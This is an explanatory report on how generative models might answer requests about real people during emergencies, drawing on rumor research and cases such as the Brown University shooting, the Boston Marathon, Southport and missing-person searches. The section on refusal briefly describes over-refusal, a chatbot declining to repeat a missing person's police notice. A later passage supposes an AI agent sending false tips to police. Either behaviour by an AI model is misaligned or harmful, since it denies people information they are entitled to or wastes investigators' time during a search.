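# How generative models should handle requests about real people in unfolding emergencies

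## What is a request about a real person in an emergency?

Generative models are AI systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request. During a shooting, a flood or a search for a missing person, people ask chatbots built on these models, such as ChatGPT or Claude, questions they would otherwise ask a search engine or a neighbour. Many of these questions are about a particular person, such as who the gunman is, whether the missing child has turned up, or what the man in the blurry photo looks like close up. Developers have to decide in advance how a model responds, although nobody may know the answer when the question is asked. Naming the wrong person can bring a crowd to an innocent person's door, but declining every such question can leave a family without the phone number it needs.

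In this report, an unfolding emergency is a dangerous event that is still in progress, or one so recent that nobody has yet established its basic facts. CDC's *Crisis and Emergency Risk Communication* (2018), a manual from the US public health agency, defines an emergency by its risk to life, health and infrastructure. For questions about people, the lack of established facts matters at least as much as the danger, because a flood can recede days before the list of missing people is accurate. Meanwhile, rumors, unverified claims that may prove true or false, circulate. Some rumors lead to misidentification, which means attaching the wrong name, face or role to a person in the event.

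### From the first call to the settled facts

On 13 December 2025 a gunman killed two students and wounded nine at Brown University in Providence, Rhode Island. The fire department took the first call at 4:05 p.m. and the university sent its first alert at 4:22, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Paxson details University response to Dec. 13 in first sit-down interview* (2026). The campus safety department announced at 4:50 that it had someone in custody, according to Sabes and Taylor's *Brown University shooting* (2025). The university retracted that at 5:11. President Trump posted the same claim at 5:44 and withdrew it at 6:03, according to FOX 9's *Brown University shooting*. That night the university explained that a man had in fact been in custody but that questioning had ruled him out, in an update quoted in Michigan Public's *2 killed and 9 injured in Brown University shooting*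 (2025).

It happened again with a different man. Early on Sunday, officials announced that they had detained a "person of interest", a police phrase for someone whom investigators connect with a case but have not charged. The police chief put his age in the 30s, but two people familiar with the matter told the Associated Press that he was 24 (Kruesi, Swinhart and Ramer, 2025, *Authorities release person of interest detained in Brown University shooting*). Officials never released his name, though it leaked. They let him go late that evening, and the state's attorney general said that the evidence "now points in a different direction". The authorities did not name the suspect until Thursday night, when he was already dead. Eight months later, Brown University stated that the attacker was a 48-year-old who had studied there for three semesters and formally withdrawn in 2003.

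The false reports at Brown began with official sources. The university and the president both said that police had the gunman, in good faith as far as anyone knows. A chatbot that repeated only official statements would have been wrong at 4:55 p.m. and right at 5:15. Whether a claim is official is therefore a separate question from whether it is established, and what a claim means depends partly on when it was made.

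Counts of the missing change in much the same way. Days after the Texas floods of 4 July 2025, officials listed more than 160 people as unaccounted for in Kerr County. The Associated Press reported in *Officials say 3 people still missing from deadly July 4 Texas floods* (2025) that the figure later fell to nearly 100 and then, on 19 July, to three. Many of those people had been safe, and officials took them off the list after checking, Texas Public Radio (2025) reported. A model asked in the first week whether someone on the list was dead could honestly say only that the person was listed as unaccounted for.

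### The people concerned

Missing people usually gain from attention while the search lasts, which is why police publish their faces. Victims and their families should hear the news from a relative or an official before they see it on a screen, and on the night of the Brown shooting officials were still working with hospitals to identify some of the wounded. Suspects may be the wrong people, and even the right ones face a trial if they live. Rescuers and officials act in a public role, so questions about how they did their job are fair, but a firefighter's home address has nothing to do with the job. Bystanders wrongly drawn in have nothing to gain from being discussed.

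People also move between these groups. The man police detained on Sunday went from suspect to wronged bystander within a day. According to The Brown Daily Herald's *External review finds Dec. 13 shooting likely could not have been prevented* (2026), a Brown graduate whose Reddit post was integral to finding the gunman had been known to campus officers for trespassing, without any threat, in the building where the shooting took place. On Saturday evening, a stranger who had his photo and suspected him could have made a plausible case against him.

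Most of those at risk of misidentification are private people, meaning people with no public role before the event. In a 1974 libel ruling, the U.S. Supreme Court explained why they need more protection than public figures. A magazine had falsely tied a Chicago lawyer to a supposed Communist campaign against the police and implied that he had a criminal record. He had actually represented the family of a youth whom a policeman had killed. The Court reasoned that the first remedy for defamation is to contradict the lie, and that politicians and celebrities can reach an audience to do this, while private people mostly cannot. It gave more weight to a second reason, that public figures have generally chosen a life in which others discuss them. It concluded that a public figure must show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, but that states may let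 a private person recover damages by proving a lesser degree of fault. The Court still refused to hold publishers liable for every factual error, because fear of making one would suppress true statements too.

Social media has weakened the first reason somewhat, since anyone can now post a denial. But people who saw the accusation may not see the reply, and an emergency leaves little time to write one. In Providence, the detained man's name became public hours before officials announced his release, and he spent those hours in custody. The rebuttal that mattered came from the attorney general, who called the leak "unfortunate", according to The Signal's *Person of interest in deadly Brown University shooting released* (2025).

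### Six kinds of request

Users make six kinds of requests about such people: they ask a model to report what is known, check a claim, identify or locate someone, depict someone, alter a real image, or act on the user's behalf. These are easiest to tell apart in a single case, so an invented one follows.

Marta, 67, leaves her house in a river town on a Tuesday evening, during a flood warning, and does not come home. On Wednesday morning the police publish an appeal. Like real appeals, such as the City of Calgary's *Missing senior* (2026), it includes a photograph, a description, the time and place of the last sighting, and contact details. By noon the neighbourhood's online group has one post saying she is dead, another saying her nephew shouted at her on Tuesday, and a doorbell-camera still of a woman and a man standing near the bridge.

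A neighbour who asks what the police have said about Marta wants a report of what is known. The answer can be useful even if it is incomplete. CDC advises communicators that an accurate message can admit what is unknown, as long as it also tells people how responders are trying to find out. An answer about Marta would include the green coat, the bus stop at 6:40 p.m., the fact that police have not said which way she walked, and the time of the notice that provided these details.

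Another neighbour has seen the post about her death and asks whether it is true. This is a request to check a claim that the user has supplied. During the search for a boy in Calgary in July 2026, one false report said he was dead while police were still looking for him alive, according to The Canadian Press' *Police warn AI images clouding search for missing 11-year-old boy in Calgary* (2026). The request is harder to handle when the question assumes the claim. If the nephew did nothing, "Why did the nephew do it?" contains a false premise, an untrue assumption built into the wording, and any direct answer accuses him.

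Some users ask a model to identify or locate a person or place. They might upload the doorbell still and ask who the man is, or ask which bridge a photo shows or where the nephew lives. Knowing which bridge it is might help searchers decide where to look. A relative who wants to check on the nephew might ask for his address, but so might a man with a grudge, and both could use exactly the same words.

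The police photograph shows Marta in a summer dress, so a volunteer asks a model for a picture of her in the green coat. This is a request to depict someone. The picture may help people recognise her if it is on a poster with a caption, but it looks like a photo of a real sighting when it is shared without the caption.

Requests to alter a real image are a separate kind, because the result keeps the credibility of the original. If the volunteer asks a model to sharpen the man's face in the doorbell still, the bridge, the rain and the time stamp stay the same, and viewers will tend to trust the new face as they trust the rest of the frame.

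The sixth kind of request asks the model to act outside the chat. Some models can now operate software for a user; OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, for instance, lists computer use among that model's purposes. Marta's neighbour could have an assistant send a tip to the police, post an appeal, or write to the nephew's employer. A good tip can help a great deal, as the one at Brown did. But if a sent message contains an error, it has already reached someone else, whereas an error in a chat answer reaches only the user, who may doubt it.

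One conversation can include several kinds of request. For example, the neighbour who begins with the police notice may ask for the nephew's address ten minutes later.

### Where the answers and pictures come from

A language model learns from a fixed body of text that stops at a date called the training cutoff. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra's cutoff as 30 April 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists a June cutoff and a release date of 1 September 2026, so that model's newest training data was about two months old at release. Neither model could have learned in training about a woman who disappeared this morning.

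For anything that recent, a chatbot depends on retrieval, which means searching for current pages and writing its answer from them. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for software developers, describes the steps. The model decides from the user's message whether to search. The system runs the search and returns the results, each with an address, a title and the date the page was last updated. The model may search again before writing a reply with citations. A developer can limit the search to chosen sites, exclude particular sites, or leave the tool out, so the same model may have access to this morning's news in one product and not in another.

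The guide lists recent events as a reason to search, but it lists analysis of material already in the conversation as something Claude handles without searching. If a user pastes in the post about Marta's death and asks what to make of it, the request fits both descriptions. If Claude doesn't search, it has only the post and its old training data to work from.

A search doesn't settle the matter either. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* that early reporting is incomplete and changes as facts surface, so the model has to judge sources of uncertain quality and reconcile conflicting accounts. In the Brown coverage, the full headline of the Michigan Public article announces a person of interest "now in custody". The article was last updated at 2:04 p.m. on Sunday, about nine hours before the man's release. It was accurate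 at the time, but a model that found it on Monday and overlooked the time of the update would have reported that an innocent man was still in custody. Marta's case is different because almost nobody outside her town has written about her. This makes her name a data void, a subject on which searches find little reliable material, so false material fills the results.

Pictures raise a more basic difficulty, because an image model can make them without recording a real scene. A camera records light from a scene, even if a phone then processes that light heavily, sometimes with learned software. An image model has learned from many captioned pictures how words correspond to the look of things. In one common design, it starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step until a picture that fits the request remains. If someone asks for a picture of Marta by the river, the model produces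 a plausible woman by a plausible river, with no information about where Marta is.

Sharpening a face works on the same principle, though this is less obvious to the person asking for it. Suppose the man's face in the doorbell camera image measures 20 by 20 pixels, and the user wants it at 400 by 400. The model has to produce 160,000 pixels from 400. Many different faces would shrink to the same 400 pixels, and the model generates one of them. The result may look very convincing, but it is no better as evidence than the blurry original, and it may happen to resemble someone who lives nearby.

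### Refusal, friction and provenance

Developers have three broad responses, which they can combine. One is refusal, which means declining all or part of a request, as when a chatbot will not name the man in the doorbell still. The typical mistake with refusal is over-refusal, which Anthropic describes as refusing to respond to benign prompts. A chatbot would be over-refusing if it would not repeat the phone number on Marta's police notice because the notice concerns a named private person.

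Friction is a step that slows, narrows or redirects a request without blocking it. When the neighbour wants a public post about the nephew's shouting, the assistant might first ask whether she heard it herself, then offer to turn what she knows into a message to the police instead.

Provenance is information about where content came from and how someone made or altered it. The picture of Marta in her green coat could carry a visible label saying that AI generated it, and the file could include a record of the same fact. A stranger who receives the picture on Thursday without the poster could then still find out that it is not a real photograph of her by the river.

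## How do false claims about people spread before the facts are known?

After the Brown shooting, the first false reports came from officials. False claims about people also start among the public, often when officials say very little. Much of the theory about how this happens dates from the Second World War and the decades after it.

### Why rumors start

Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 left Americans frightened and short of news, partly because of wartime censorship. People told one another that the fleet was "wiped out" and that Washington dared not admit it. In *The Basic Psychology of Rumor*, a 1945 paper reprinted in 1960, the psychologists Allport and Postman concluded from such stories that rumors about a subject circulate in proportion to how important it is to people and how ambiguous their information about it is. They later wrote this as R ∼ i × a, where R is the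 amount of rumor, i is importance and a is ambiguity. Because importance and ambiguity are multiplied, there should be no rumor if either is zero. Marta's disappearance matters to her neighbors but hardly at all to strangers a thousand miles away, so the rumors stay in town. If she comes home, there is no more ambiguity about whether she is alive, and the rumors of her death should stop.

On this rule, official silence sustains rumor as long as people care about the subject. A clear statement should reduce it, but only among people who trust the speaker. Allport and Postman tested this almost by accident. On 20 February 1942 they asked about 200 college students whether the losses at Pearl Harbor were greater than the government had reported, and 68 percent said they were. Three days later President Roosevelt gave a radio speech denying the rumors. On 25 February a comparable group of students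 answered the same question. About two thirds of those who had missed the speech still believed in greater losses, compared with about 44 percent of those who had heard or read it. The students chose whether to hear or read the speech, so it may have had less effect than the gap suggests. The speech also came eleven weeks after the attack.

Allport and Postman's formula has a weaker basis than its fame suggests. *The Unravelling of Rumour and Gossip* (Rosnow and Foster, 2008) points out that they adapted it from earlier work on how people make predictions, not from research on rumors. The formula also leaves out emotion, although very anxious people are less likely to check whether a story makes sense before passing it on. The claim that importance matters has better evidence. In *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion*, Schachter and Burdick (1955) planted a rumor in a girls'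 school and found far more retelling when the issue was important.

The sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani treated rumor as a way for a group to solve a problem in *Improvised news* (1966). His encyclopedia article *Rumor* describes what happens when people want more news than official channels supply. They pool what they have seen and heard, interpret it through their existing assumptions, and settle on the version that seems most plausible.

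Shibutani argued that when officials are silent, the public investigates for itself, and how well it does depends on how excited people are. When excitement is mild, people criticise what they hear and arrive at a reasonably accurate account. He cites a study of American soldiers in the South Pacific in which many reports became more accurate as they spread, because the men checked what they could and stopped listening to unreliable comrades. In a catastrophe or a mob, people accept claims that suit the mood but that they would otherwise question. Shibutani also thought that denials usually fail, because a rumor has to be plausible to develop at all.

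These accounts lead to different advice about unofficial claims. Allport and Postman concluded that a rumor is never a valid guide to belief or conduct, and a chatbot built on that view would rely only on confirmed reports. Shibutani's account allows that some unofficial claims turn out to be useful. The Brown case supports his view, because an unofficial Reddit post helped find the gunman, while the university's official announcement of an arrest was wrong. But investigators could check the post against other evidence, which most of its readers could not do.

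Allport and Postman also tested how retelling changes a story. One volunteer heard a description of a picture, with about twenty details, and repeated it to a second volunteer who could not see the picture, who repeated it to a third, and so on. After five or six retellings, about 70 percent of the details were gone, and the rest had changed to fit what people expected. One picture showed a white man holding a razor while arguing with a Black man. In more than half of the experiments, volunteers ended up describing the razor as being in the Black man's hand. Retelling does not always distort a story, and Schachter and Burdick found no distortion in their school rumor. But in an emergency, the details most worth keeping are the doubts, such as "he looks a bit like" or "someone told me", and these are easy to drop.

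### Three rumors after the Boston Marathon bombing

On 15 April 2013, two bombs near the finish line of the Boston Marathon killed three people and injured 264. In *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes*, Starbird, Maddock and colleagues analysed about 10.6 million tweets from the next six days, collected by filtering for words such as "boston" and "explosion". The collection began about two and a half hours after the bombs and had some gaps. They picked three rumors that later proved false and labelled each distinct tweet about them as misinformation, a correction or something else. They gave every copy of a tweet the same label, so a retweet counts as much as an original.

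| Rumor | False tweets | Corrections | False tweets per correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A girl died while running the marathon | 90,668 | 2,046 | 44 |
| US forces or security contractors carried out the attack | 3,793 | 212 | 18 |
| A missing student was one of the bombers | 22,819 | 4,485 | 5 |

The rumor about the girl grew out of a news report. At about 6:30 p.m. NBC News announced on Twitter that an eight-year-old spectator had died. Some 45 minutes later a user wrote that the victim was a girl who had been running, and minutes after that another user deliberately added a fake picture. The data include only 33 retweets of that post, but other people soon wrote their own versions. Corrections peaked at roughly the same time as the false tweets, which continued at a low level after the corrections had faded away.

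The rumor about the student began because people thought he looked like one of the bombing suspects. He was 22 and had been missing for a month, and his family had used the press and social media to look for him, so people could easily find out what he looked like. At 5:10 p.m. on 18 April the FBI released grainy pictures of two suspects. At 7:39 p.m. a former classmate tweeted that one of them looked like him, and Reddit users took up the idea in a thread. From 8 p.m. until 2 a.m. people posted one to three tweets a minute linking him to the bombing, most of them speculative.

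Shortly before 3 a.m., during a manhunt, two users wrote that Boston police had identified the suspects, including the student. One cited the police radio scanner. The police had not identified him, but within twenty minutes false tweets rose from 40 to 4,690 per ten minutes, and some news organisations repeated the claim. The evidence against the student had not improved since midnight, but people now thought the police had named him, and the earlier doubts disappeared.

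The FBI named the real suspects, two brothers, at about 6:40 a.m. Corrections had begun to outnumber the false tweets before then, and the announcement ended the rumor within a few hours, probably because it identified the suspects with better evidence. The student had died weeks before the bombing, although nobody found his body until 23 April. Unlike the rumor about him, the story about US agents came back after police had caught the surviving brother. Starbird and colleagues found that people correcting that story mostly criticised the speculation among themselves, without talking to those who believed it.

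An earlier study of tweets about the 2010 earthquake in Chile found about one correction for every false tweet, which suggested that crowds might correct themselves. But that study left out retweets, according to the University of Washington's *Hold that RT*, so its ratio is not comparable with Boston's. Neither ratio measures how many people believed what they read. The Boston totals also don't show timing. Corrections about the student came late and continued long after the rumor had died, so a person or chatbot searching for his name at 3 a.m. would have found far more than five false tweets for every correction.

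### Does false news spread faster than true news?

The Boston study covers only false rumors, so it cannot show whether true ones would have spread differently. *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) compares the two. It traces about 126,000 Twitter cascades, from 2006 to 2017, of claims that six fact-checking organisations had investigated. A cascade is an original tweet and its unbroken chain of retweets, so ten people who post the same claim separately start ten cascades. Science News reported that the cascades covered about 2,400 news stories.

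False claims reached 1,500 people about six times as fast as true ones. True claims rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1 percent of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000. False claims were 70 percent more likely to be retweeted, even after the researchers accounted for the age, activity and following of the account that posted them. Automated accounts sped up true and false claims about equally, so the difference came from human sharing. Novelty may be one reason, since false claims differed more from what users had seen in the previous 60 days and drew replies that expressed more surprise and disgust. Vosoughi and colleagues do not claim to have shown that novelty causes people to share.

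The "true" claims in these data are only those that a fact-checker thought worth investigating, which excludes most ordinary news. To test whether this had skewed the results, the researchers had three students check another 13,240 cascades that no fact-checker had covered, and the pattern was nearly identical. The figures may not apply to emergencies, because natural disasters were the smallest of the seven topics in the data and the effects were strongest for politics.

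Vosoughi and colleagues also reported that false claims spread deeper, through longer chains of retweets, and more broadly. But large cascades are usually deeper and broader than small ones, whatever they are about. Juul and Ugander's *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021) reanalysed the same data, comparing true and false cascades of the same size, and the differences in shape almost vanished. According to Stanford University's *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021), if a true story and a false one had each reached 100 people, nobody could tell them apart from the pattern of sharing.

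It is still true that people shared false claims at a higher rate, and that false claims therefore reached more people. The six-to-one figure still describes the tweets in the sample, but the higher sharing rate is enough to explain it. The idea that false news takes a distinctive route through a network has not held up. For developers, this means the shape of a rumor's early spread is a poor guide to whether it is true.

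### What a two-hour delay costs

Researchers often use models of disease to describe how rumors spread. *Detection of Rumors and Their Sources in Social Networks* (Sattarov and Choi, 2025) describes the simplest version, in which people who have not heard a rumor are "susceptible" and people who have received it are "infected". A rumor's reproduction number is the average number of new sharers that each sharer produces. The rumor grows if this number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

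Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten of Marta's neighbours post that her nephew killed her. Each sharer leads to an average of 1.5 new sharers, who post 20 minutes later. After an hour, about 81 people have shared the claim, 34 of them in the latest round. The police then publish a correction, after which each sharer leads to an average of only 0.5 new ones. Those 34 people lead to 17 more, who lead to about 8 more, and so on, adding about 34 in all and bringing the total to about 115.

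Suppose the police publish the same correction two hours later. The rumor has gone through six more rounds, and 1,133 people have shared it, 384 of them in the latest round. Those 384 lead to about 384 more. The total is just under 1,520 sharers, about 1,400 more than without the delay and 13 times as many.

How many sharers a delay adds depends heavily on the reproduction number. At 1.2 instead of 1.5, the total would be about 71 without the delay and 311 with it, a difference of only 240. At 0.8, the rumor would stop at about 50 people even without a correction. A modest difference in people's willingness to share, such as one that raises the reproduction number from 1.2 to 1.5, can therefore produce the much larger cascades that Vosoughi and colleagues found for false news.

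Real rumors grow less smoothly than the one in this example. Their growth slows as fewer people are left who haven't heard them, and sharing declines with time. Starbird and colleagues cite an estimate that half of all retweets come within an hour of the original. Outside events can also cause sudden jumps. False tweets in Boston rose from 40 to 4,690 in twenty minutes, which would have taken almost four hours at the example's growth rate. Kauk, Kreysa and Schweinberger (2025), in *Large-scale analysis of fact-checked stories on Twitter reveals graded effects of ambiguity*, note that simple epidemic models often miss the repeated peaks in real data because of such outside events. The example also overstates the effect of the police correction by assuming that it reaches everyone at once.

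An early correction can help even before anyone knows what happened. An hour into the rumor about Marta, the police may not know whether the nephew did anything, but they can still say that they have not named a suspect. At 3 a.m. in Boston, a statement that police had not identified anyone would have been accurate and would have removed the only new reason to believe the claim about the student.

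### A false name after the Southport stabbings

On 29 July 2024 an attacker stabbed three girls to death in Southport, in northwest England. Police arrested a 17-year-old but did not name him. People online supplied a false name and described the attacker as a Muslim asylum seeker. The suspect had been born in Cardiff, and police announced on 30 July that the name was wrong. Disorder nevertheless spread across England and Northern Ireland for more than a week and injured more than 300 police officers, according to Gulf News' *Watchdog flags UK police failures over anti-immigration riots*.

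Both classic theories would predict rumors here, since the crime horrified people and the police were withholding the fact the public most wanted. The police had reason to be cautious, because what they publish about a suspect can affect a trial. In *HMICFRS review of police handling of intelligence during 2024 disorder*, the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners called for countering false narratives "whilst protecting the integrity of the criminal legal process".

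Like Marta's name, an invented name is a data void, and in the first hours most search results for it contain the accusation. Someone who searches further may find more sites that repeat it and take them for independent confirmation. The false name given to the rescuer in the 2025 Bondi Beach attack created a similar problem. According to Rowe's *Report on police response to summer riots*, Britain's police inspectorate urged forces to "fill the information void with the truth". Even a short police notice that a name is wrong gives a search engine or chatbot something accurate to find.

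How much the false claim contributed to the riots is harder to establish. The government had asked the inspectorate, HMICFRS, to review how police responded. Its first report, *An inspection of the police response to the public disorder* (December 2024), said a second would cover misinformation that "inflamed, incited or brought about more widespread disorder". Inflaming a riot is different from causing one, and the phrase presupposed some causal role before the inspectors had reported on it. Cheshire PCC (2025), the office of one county's police and crime commissioner, summarized the second report, published in May 2025, as finding that misinformation "significantly fueled unrest". Jacques (2025), in *Police ill-equipped to tackle impact of online content during serious disorder*, went further, writing that misinformation sparked much of the violence.

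The inspectorate's first report also points to other causes. Rowe's *Midsummer riots report* describes its conclusion that the risk of disorder had been greater than police believed, partly because of disorder at hotels housing asylum seekers in 2023. So some of the anger existed before anyone made up a name. A judge let the media name the real suspect on 1 August, yet the rioting went on for days.

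The false claim probably contributed to the disorder, because it blamed a Muslim asylum seeker and the disorder turned into anti-migrant rioting. But counts of posts and views can't show how much it contributed. Measuring that would require comparing towns with similar tensions but different exposure to the claim, or good evidence that rioters believed it and would otherwise have stayed at home. A review of policing isn't designed to provide either. Developers can decide not to repeat an unconfirmed name without waiting for such research, because a person who shares the name can be harmed even if nobody riots.

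### Why the same stories come back

Many rumors are new versions of old ones. Prochaska, Bayar and colleagues (2026), in *New Election, Same Old Story*, studied 568 rumors about the 2020 and 2022 US elections and found that most combined familiar actors, objects and actions. In Detroit in 2020, for example, someone filmed a man unloading a black case from a van outside a vote-counting centre at night. The case held a news crew's camera equipment, but people who already expected fraud took it for a box of smuggled ballots, and "suitcases of ballots" turned up again in later elections. Allport and Postman's volunteers similarly moved the razor into the hand where they expected it.

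Prochaska and colleagues studied elections rather than emergencies, and part of the pattern may come from their method. They relied mainly on summaries that a language model had written from up to 1,000 tweets per rumor, and they had told the model to look for actors and actions, though they also read samples of the tweets themselves. The general idea fits the emergencies above reasonably well, since the rumors about a secret government plot in Boston and an asylum seeker in Southport both had ready-made villains.

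Individual claims also return. Kauk and colleagues counted the peaks in about two million tweets on 123 fact-checked stories. Ambiguity predicted reappearance better than falsehood did. However, the two together explained only a small part of the variation, and only nine of the stories had a mixed rating. If the result holds in emergencies, claims with some truth in them will be especially persistent. "Police have the Brown gunman" was such a claim, because police had detained someone.

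Communicators can prepare for some false claims before an event happens. Spiro and Starbird argue in *Rumors Have Rules* (2023), an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, that the rumors an event will produce are sometimes predictable from earlier events of the same type. Before the next shooting, a developer could test how a model responds to a suspect picked out from a blurry photo, a claim about the attacker's religion, or a picture of a child who supposedly died. But some attackers do belong to the groups that rumors blame, so a model that dismissed every such claim would sometimes be wrong.

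## How do crowds help or hinder a live search or investigation?

In *Convergence Behavior in Disasters* (1957), a report for the US National Research Council, Charles Fritz and J. H. Mathewson studied the movement of people, messages and supplies toward a disaster site, which they called convergence. After a tornado, for example, sightseers' cars can block the road that ambulances need, worried callers can jam the phone lines, and relief workers may have to sort truckloads of clothes that nobody asked for.

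Fritz and Mathewson identified five types of people who come to a disaster. Returnees are residents going back to their homes, and the anxious are looking for relatives or friends. Helpers want to be useful, the curious want to see what happened, and exploiters want to steal or make money. Different types require different responses. A reliable list of survivors may persuade an anxious father to stay at home, but it will not deter a thief. A roadblock stops both, but it also stops helpers such as off-duty nurses.

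All of these people can now converge online. Someone in another country can join a search by posting a comment, so police inboxes fill up as well as the roads. The curious can also publish theories and gain an audience. Some then travel to the scene to film, as happened in an English village in 2023.

### The search for Nicola Bulley

On the morning of 27 January 2023, Nicola Bulley disappeared while walking her dog beside the River Wyre in Lancashire, in northwest England. One dog walker saw her at 9:10, and at 9:33 another found her phone on a bench, still connected to an online meeting. From the first day, police thought she had probably fallen into the river. A member of the public found her body there on 19 February, and the coroner ruled that her death was an accident.

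The fullest account of the public's part in the search is the College of Policing's *Independent external review of Lancashire Constabulary’s operational response* (2023). The College produces the official guidance for police practice, and its reviewers interviewed more than 70 people involved in the case. They found that over about a month the police press office logged more than 500 media calls and 75,000 incoming social media comments, compared with about 10,000 social media messages in a normal month. At times only two trained press officers were available to answer journalists' calls, and the office was also dealing with six other missing-person cases.

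These figures measure a press office's workload, not the number of tips, and they don't show that anyone left the riverbank to answer comments. There is some evidence that the volume of information from the public slowed the investigators too. The force's software for missing-person cases let only one person update a case at a time. Staff made their own spreadsheets to cope, and the full system for major investigations was not running until 12 February. The College concluded that the improvised methods caused unnecessary delays, but did not say how long they were.

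About 20 people had walked around the bench before police arrived, and several had handled Bulley's belongings. Police saw no sign of a crime and did not cordon off the area. The College thought they should have, because if the theory about the river had been wrong, any evidence of a crime would have been lost.

The later visitors were harder to manage. Police let social media influencers into the first two press conferences without checking for press passes. By 8 February amateur investigators were filming in the village, and police issued a dispersal notice, which lets officers order people to leave an area. They also assigned extra neighbourhood officers and made arrests, one of which led to a conviction. Even so, when searchers recovered the body, a member of the public got past officers into the restricted area.

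Police also had trouble with a professional, the head of a private underwater search company, who told journalists that he believed Bulley was not in the river. Her family wanted his help, and a family friend warned police that refusing it would lead to a negative press release. Police let him join the search. On 7 February his sonar picked up an object in a stretch of river that police had already searched, and a police diver found tree branches there. He also told the family that he might have found the place where someone had left her body. The force told the reviewers that it had to divert officers to the family as a result. He told the reviewers that police had never asked him to stop speaking to the media.

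### How speculation led to a disclosure

People online began to speculate that Bulley's partner was involved in her disappearance, although doorbell footage showed that he had been at home that morning. The police had left room for such theories. On 3 February a reporter asked whether Bulley had been ill or taking medication, and an officer replied that this was not relevant. In fact, police considered her at high risk partly because of her medical history. The College called the answer misleading and criticised the force for never correcting it.

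By mid-February, journalists were asking about a private matter at the couple's home, and police feared the coverage would put her partner in more danger. At a press conference on 15 February, police said Bulley had "specific vulnerabilities". This vague phrase prompted more questions, and that evening the force published details about her health. Her family had agreed to the wording in a hurry because officers had told them newspapers were about to publish damaging stories.

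The College judged the release lawful but "avoidable and unnecessary". It thought the force could have told journalists the background in confidence early on. This might have worked, since one local newspaper already knew the details and had decided not to print them without police confirmation. But the briefing would not have bound the influencers in the village, and it would have left the public with no better explanation than before.

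The health information police published about Bulley was true, unlike the claims about her partner. A chatbot that checked only for accuracy and an official source would have repeated that information to anyone who asked.

Despite these problems, the search was "very well conducted", according to the College of Policing's *Review into Nicola Bulley investigation published* (2023). The police had the right theory from the start, and an outside expert had predicted that the body would most likely surface on 20 February, one day after it was found. None of the review's findings "would have materially affected the outcome", according to the Lancashire Police and Crime Commissioner's *Commissioner publishes Independent Report into Nicola Bulley case* (2023).

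That statement is about the police's mistakes and doesn't measure the harm the crowd did. But the crowd cannot have prevented Bulley from being saved. UK fire services generally stop expecting to rescue an adult from water after 60 minutes, and that time had probably passed before her partner called the police at 11:01. The same distractions could do much more harm when the missing person is still alive.

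### The search for a boy in Calgary

On 16 July 2026 an 11-year-old boy walked away from a home daycare in Calgary, Canada. He was autistic and did not speak. Police asked the whole city to help and released a security camera image of him, as Gilligan (2026) reported in *New image released as search for missing 11-year-old Parker continues*.

On the fifth day, a police sergeant said people were sharing AI-altered images and videos that supposedly showed the boy or gave information about where he was, The Canadian Press reported. Police said misinformation, including the false report of his death, was diverting resources from the search. A week later, they had worked through hundreds of tips and said the AI images and videos had slowed them down (Graveland, 2026, *Police end ground search for missing Calgary boy on Day 12*). Someone had also set up a fraudulent fundraising page. Fritz and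 Mathewson would have called this person an exploiter, although the fraud didn't require going to Calgary.

A fake picture could waste police time. If it seems to show the boy at a particular bus stop, officers may want to check there before anyone establishes whether the picture is real. The police statements don't include how many officers followed such leads or for how long.

Police ended the ground search on 27 July. Two days later they found the boy dead in a pipe near a major road, and they believe he had walked into a culvert. *11-year-old Calgary boy found dead after two weeks missing* (Wood, 2026) reports that a member of the public had directed them to the area. *Body of 11-year-old Calgary boy missing for two weeks found* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that the tip was that someone had found the boy's shoe nearby. The tip came after days of warnings about false information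 from the public.

The best-documented delay in Calgary came from the handling of 911 calls, not from AI. The City of Calgary's *The City releases findings of internal review into 911 calls* describes two calls from the daycare on the day the boy disappeared. In the first, at 10:53 a.m., the caller did not want to file a missing-person report yet, but the review found that staff should still have treated the call as a top-priority police matter. They did so only at 11:41, after a second call at 11:24. A camera filmed the boy outdoors at 12:52. Nobody can know whether police would have found him if they had started 48 minutes earlier, but the city could measure the delay from its call records.

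### Which costs did anyone measure?

The evidence for the various costs in Lancashire and Calgary differs a good deal in strength.

| Cost | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| More work for the Lancashire press office | Logs of calls and messages | Counted |
| Delays in handling public information in Lancashire | The College of Policing's findings | Found by reviewers, but not measured |
| A police dive that found tree branches | Search and dive records | Documented, though checking sonar finds is normal search work |
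| Officers diverted to the Bulley family | The force's account to the reviewers | Asserted by police |
| Resources lost to misinformation in Calgary | Police statements to the media | Asserted by police |
| A late start to the Calgary police response | Times of the 911 calls | Measured, and not caused by the public |

The police claims may well be true, since officers know best how they spent their day. But a force that has not found a missing person is under pressure to explain why, and outsiders are easy to blame. A force could settle the matter by recording how long officers spent on each tip and whether it came from a fake image. This would add work during a search, but officers would only need to note when they started and finished with each tip and where it came from.

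### What 500 false tips could cost

Without such records, a hypothetical example can give a rough idea of how much police time fake images could waste. Suppose police receive 1,000 tips, 10 of them useful, and an officer needs 20 minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take about 333 hours, or about 33 hours for ten officers sharing the work. Now suppose fake images prompt people to send 500 more tips, none of them useful. Checking all 1,500 would take 500 hours, or 50 hours for the same ten officers.

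The fakes also delay the useful tips. If officers check tips in random order, they finish checking a useful one after about 17 hours on average without the fakes, and after about 25 hours with them. An eight-hour delay could decide whether a lost child survives a cold night, though it would have made no difference to whether Bulley lived.

This example assumes that officers check every tip from scratch, which they often don't need to do. If all 500 extra tips are about the same fake picture, an officer can spend 20 minutes on the first and perhaps one minute on each of the others. The extra work is then less than nine hours instead of 167. If people send 500 different pictures, each one needs the full 20 minutes. The extra work therefore depends heavily on how many different fakes people send, and image models have made different fakes easy to produce. An AI agent that can send messages could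 also submit false tips without pictures.

Officers could also sort the tips quickly before checking them properly. Suppose they spend two minutes on each of the 1,500 tips and discard 400 of the false ones. The sorting takes 50 hours and saves 133 hours of checking, a net saving of 83 hours. But they might also discard one of the ten useful tips, and in a case like Calgary's that could be the one about the shoe. Closing the tip line to avoid fake tips would lose all ten useful ones.

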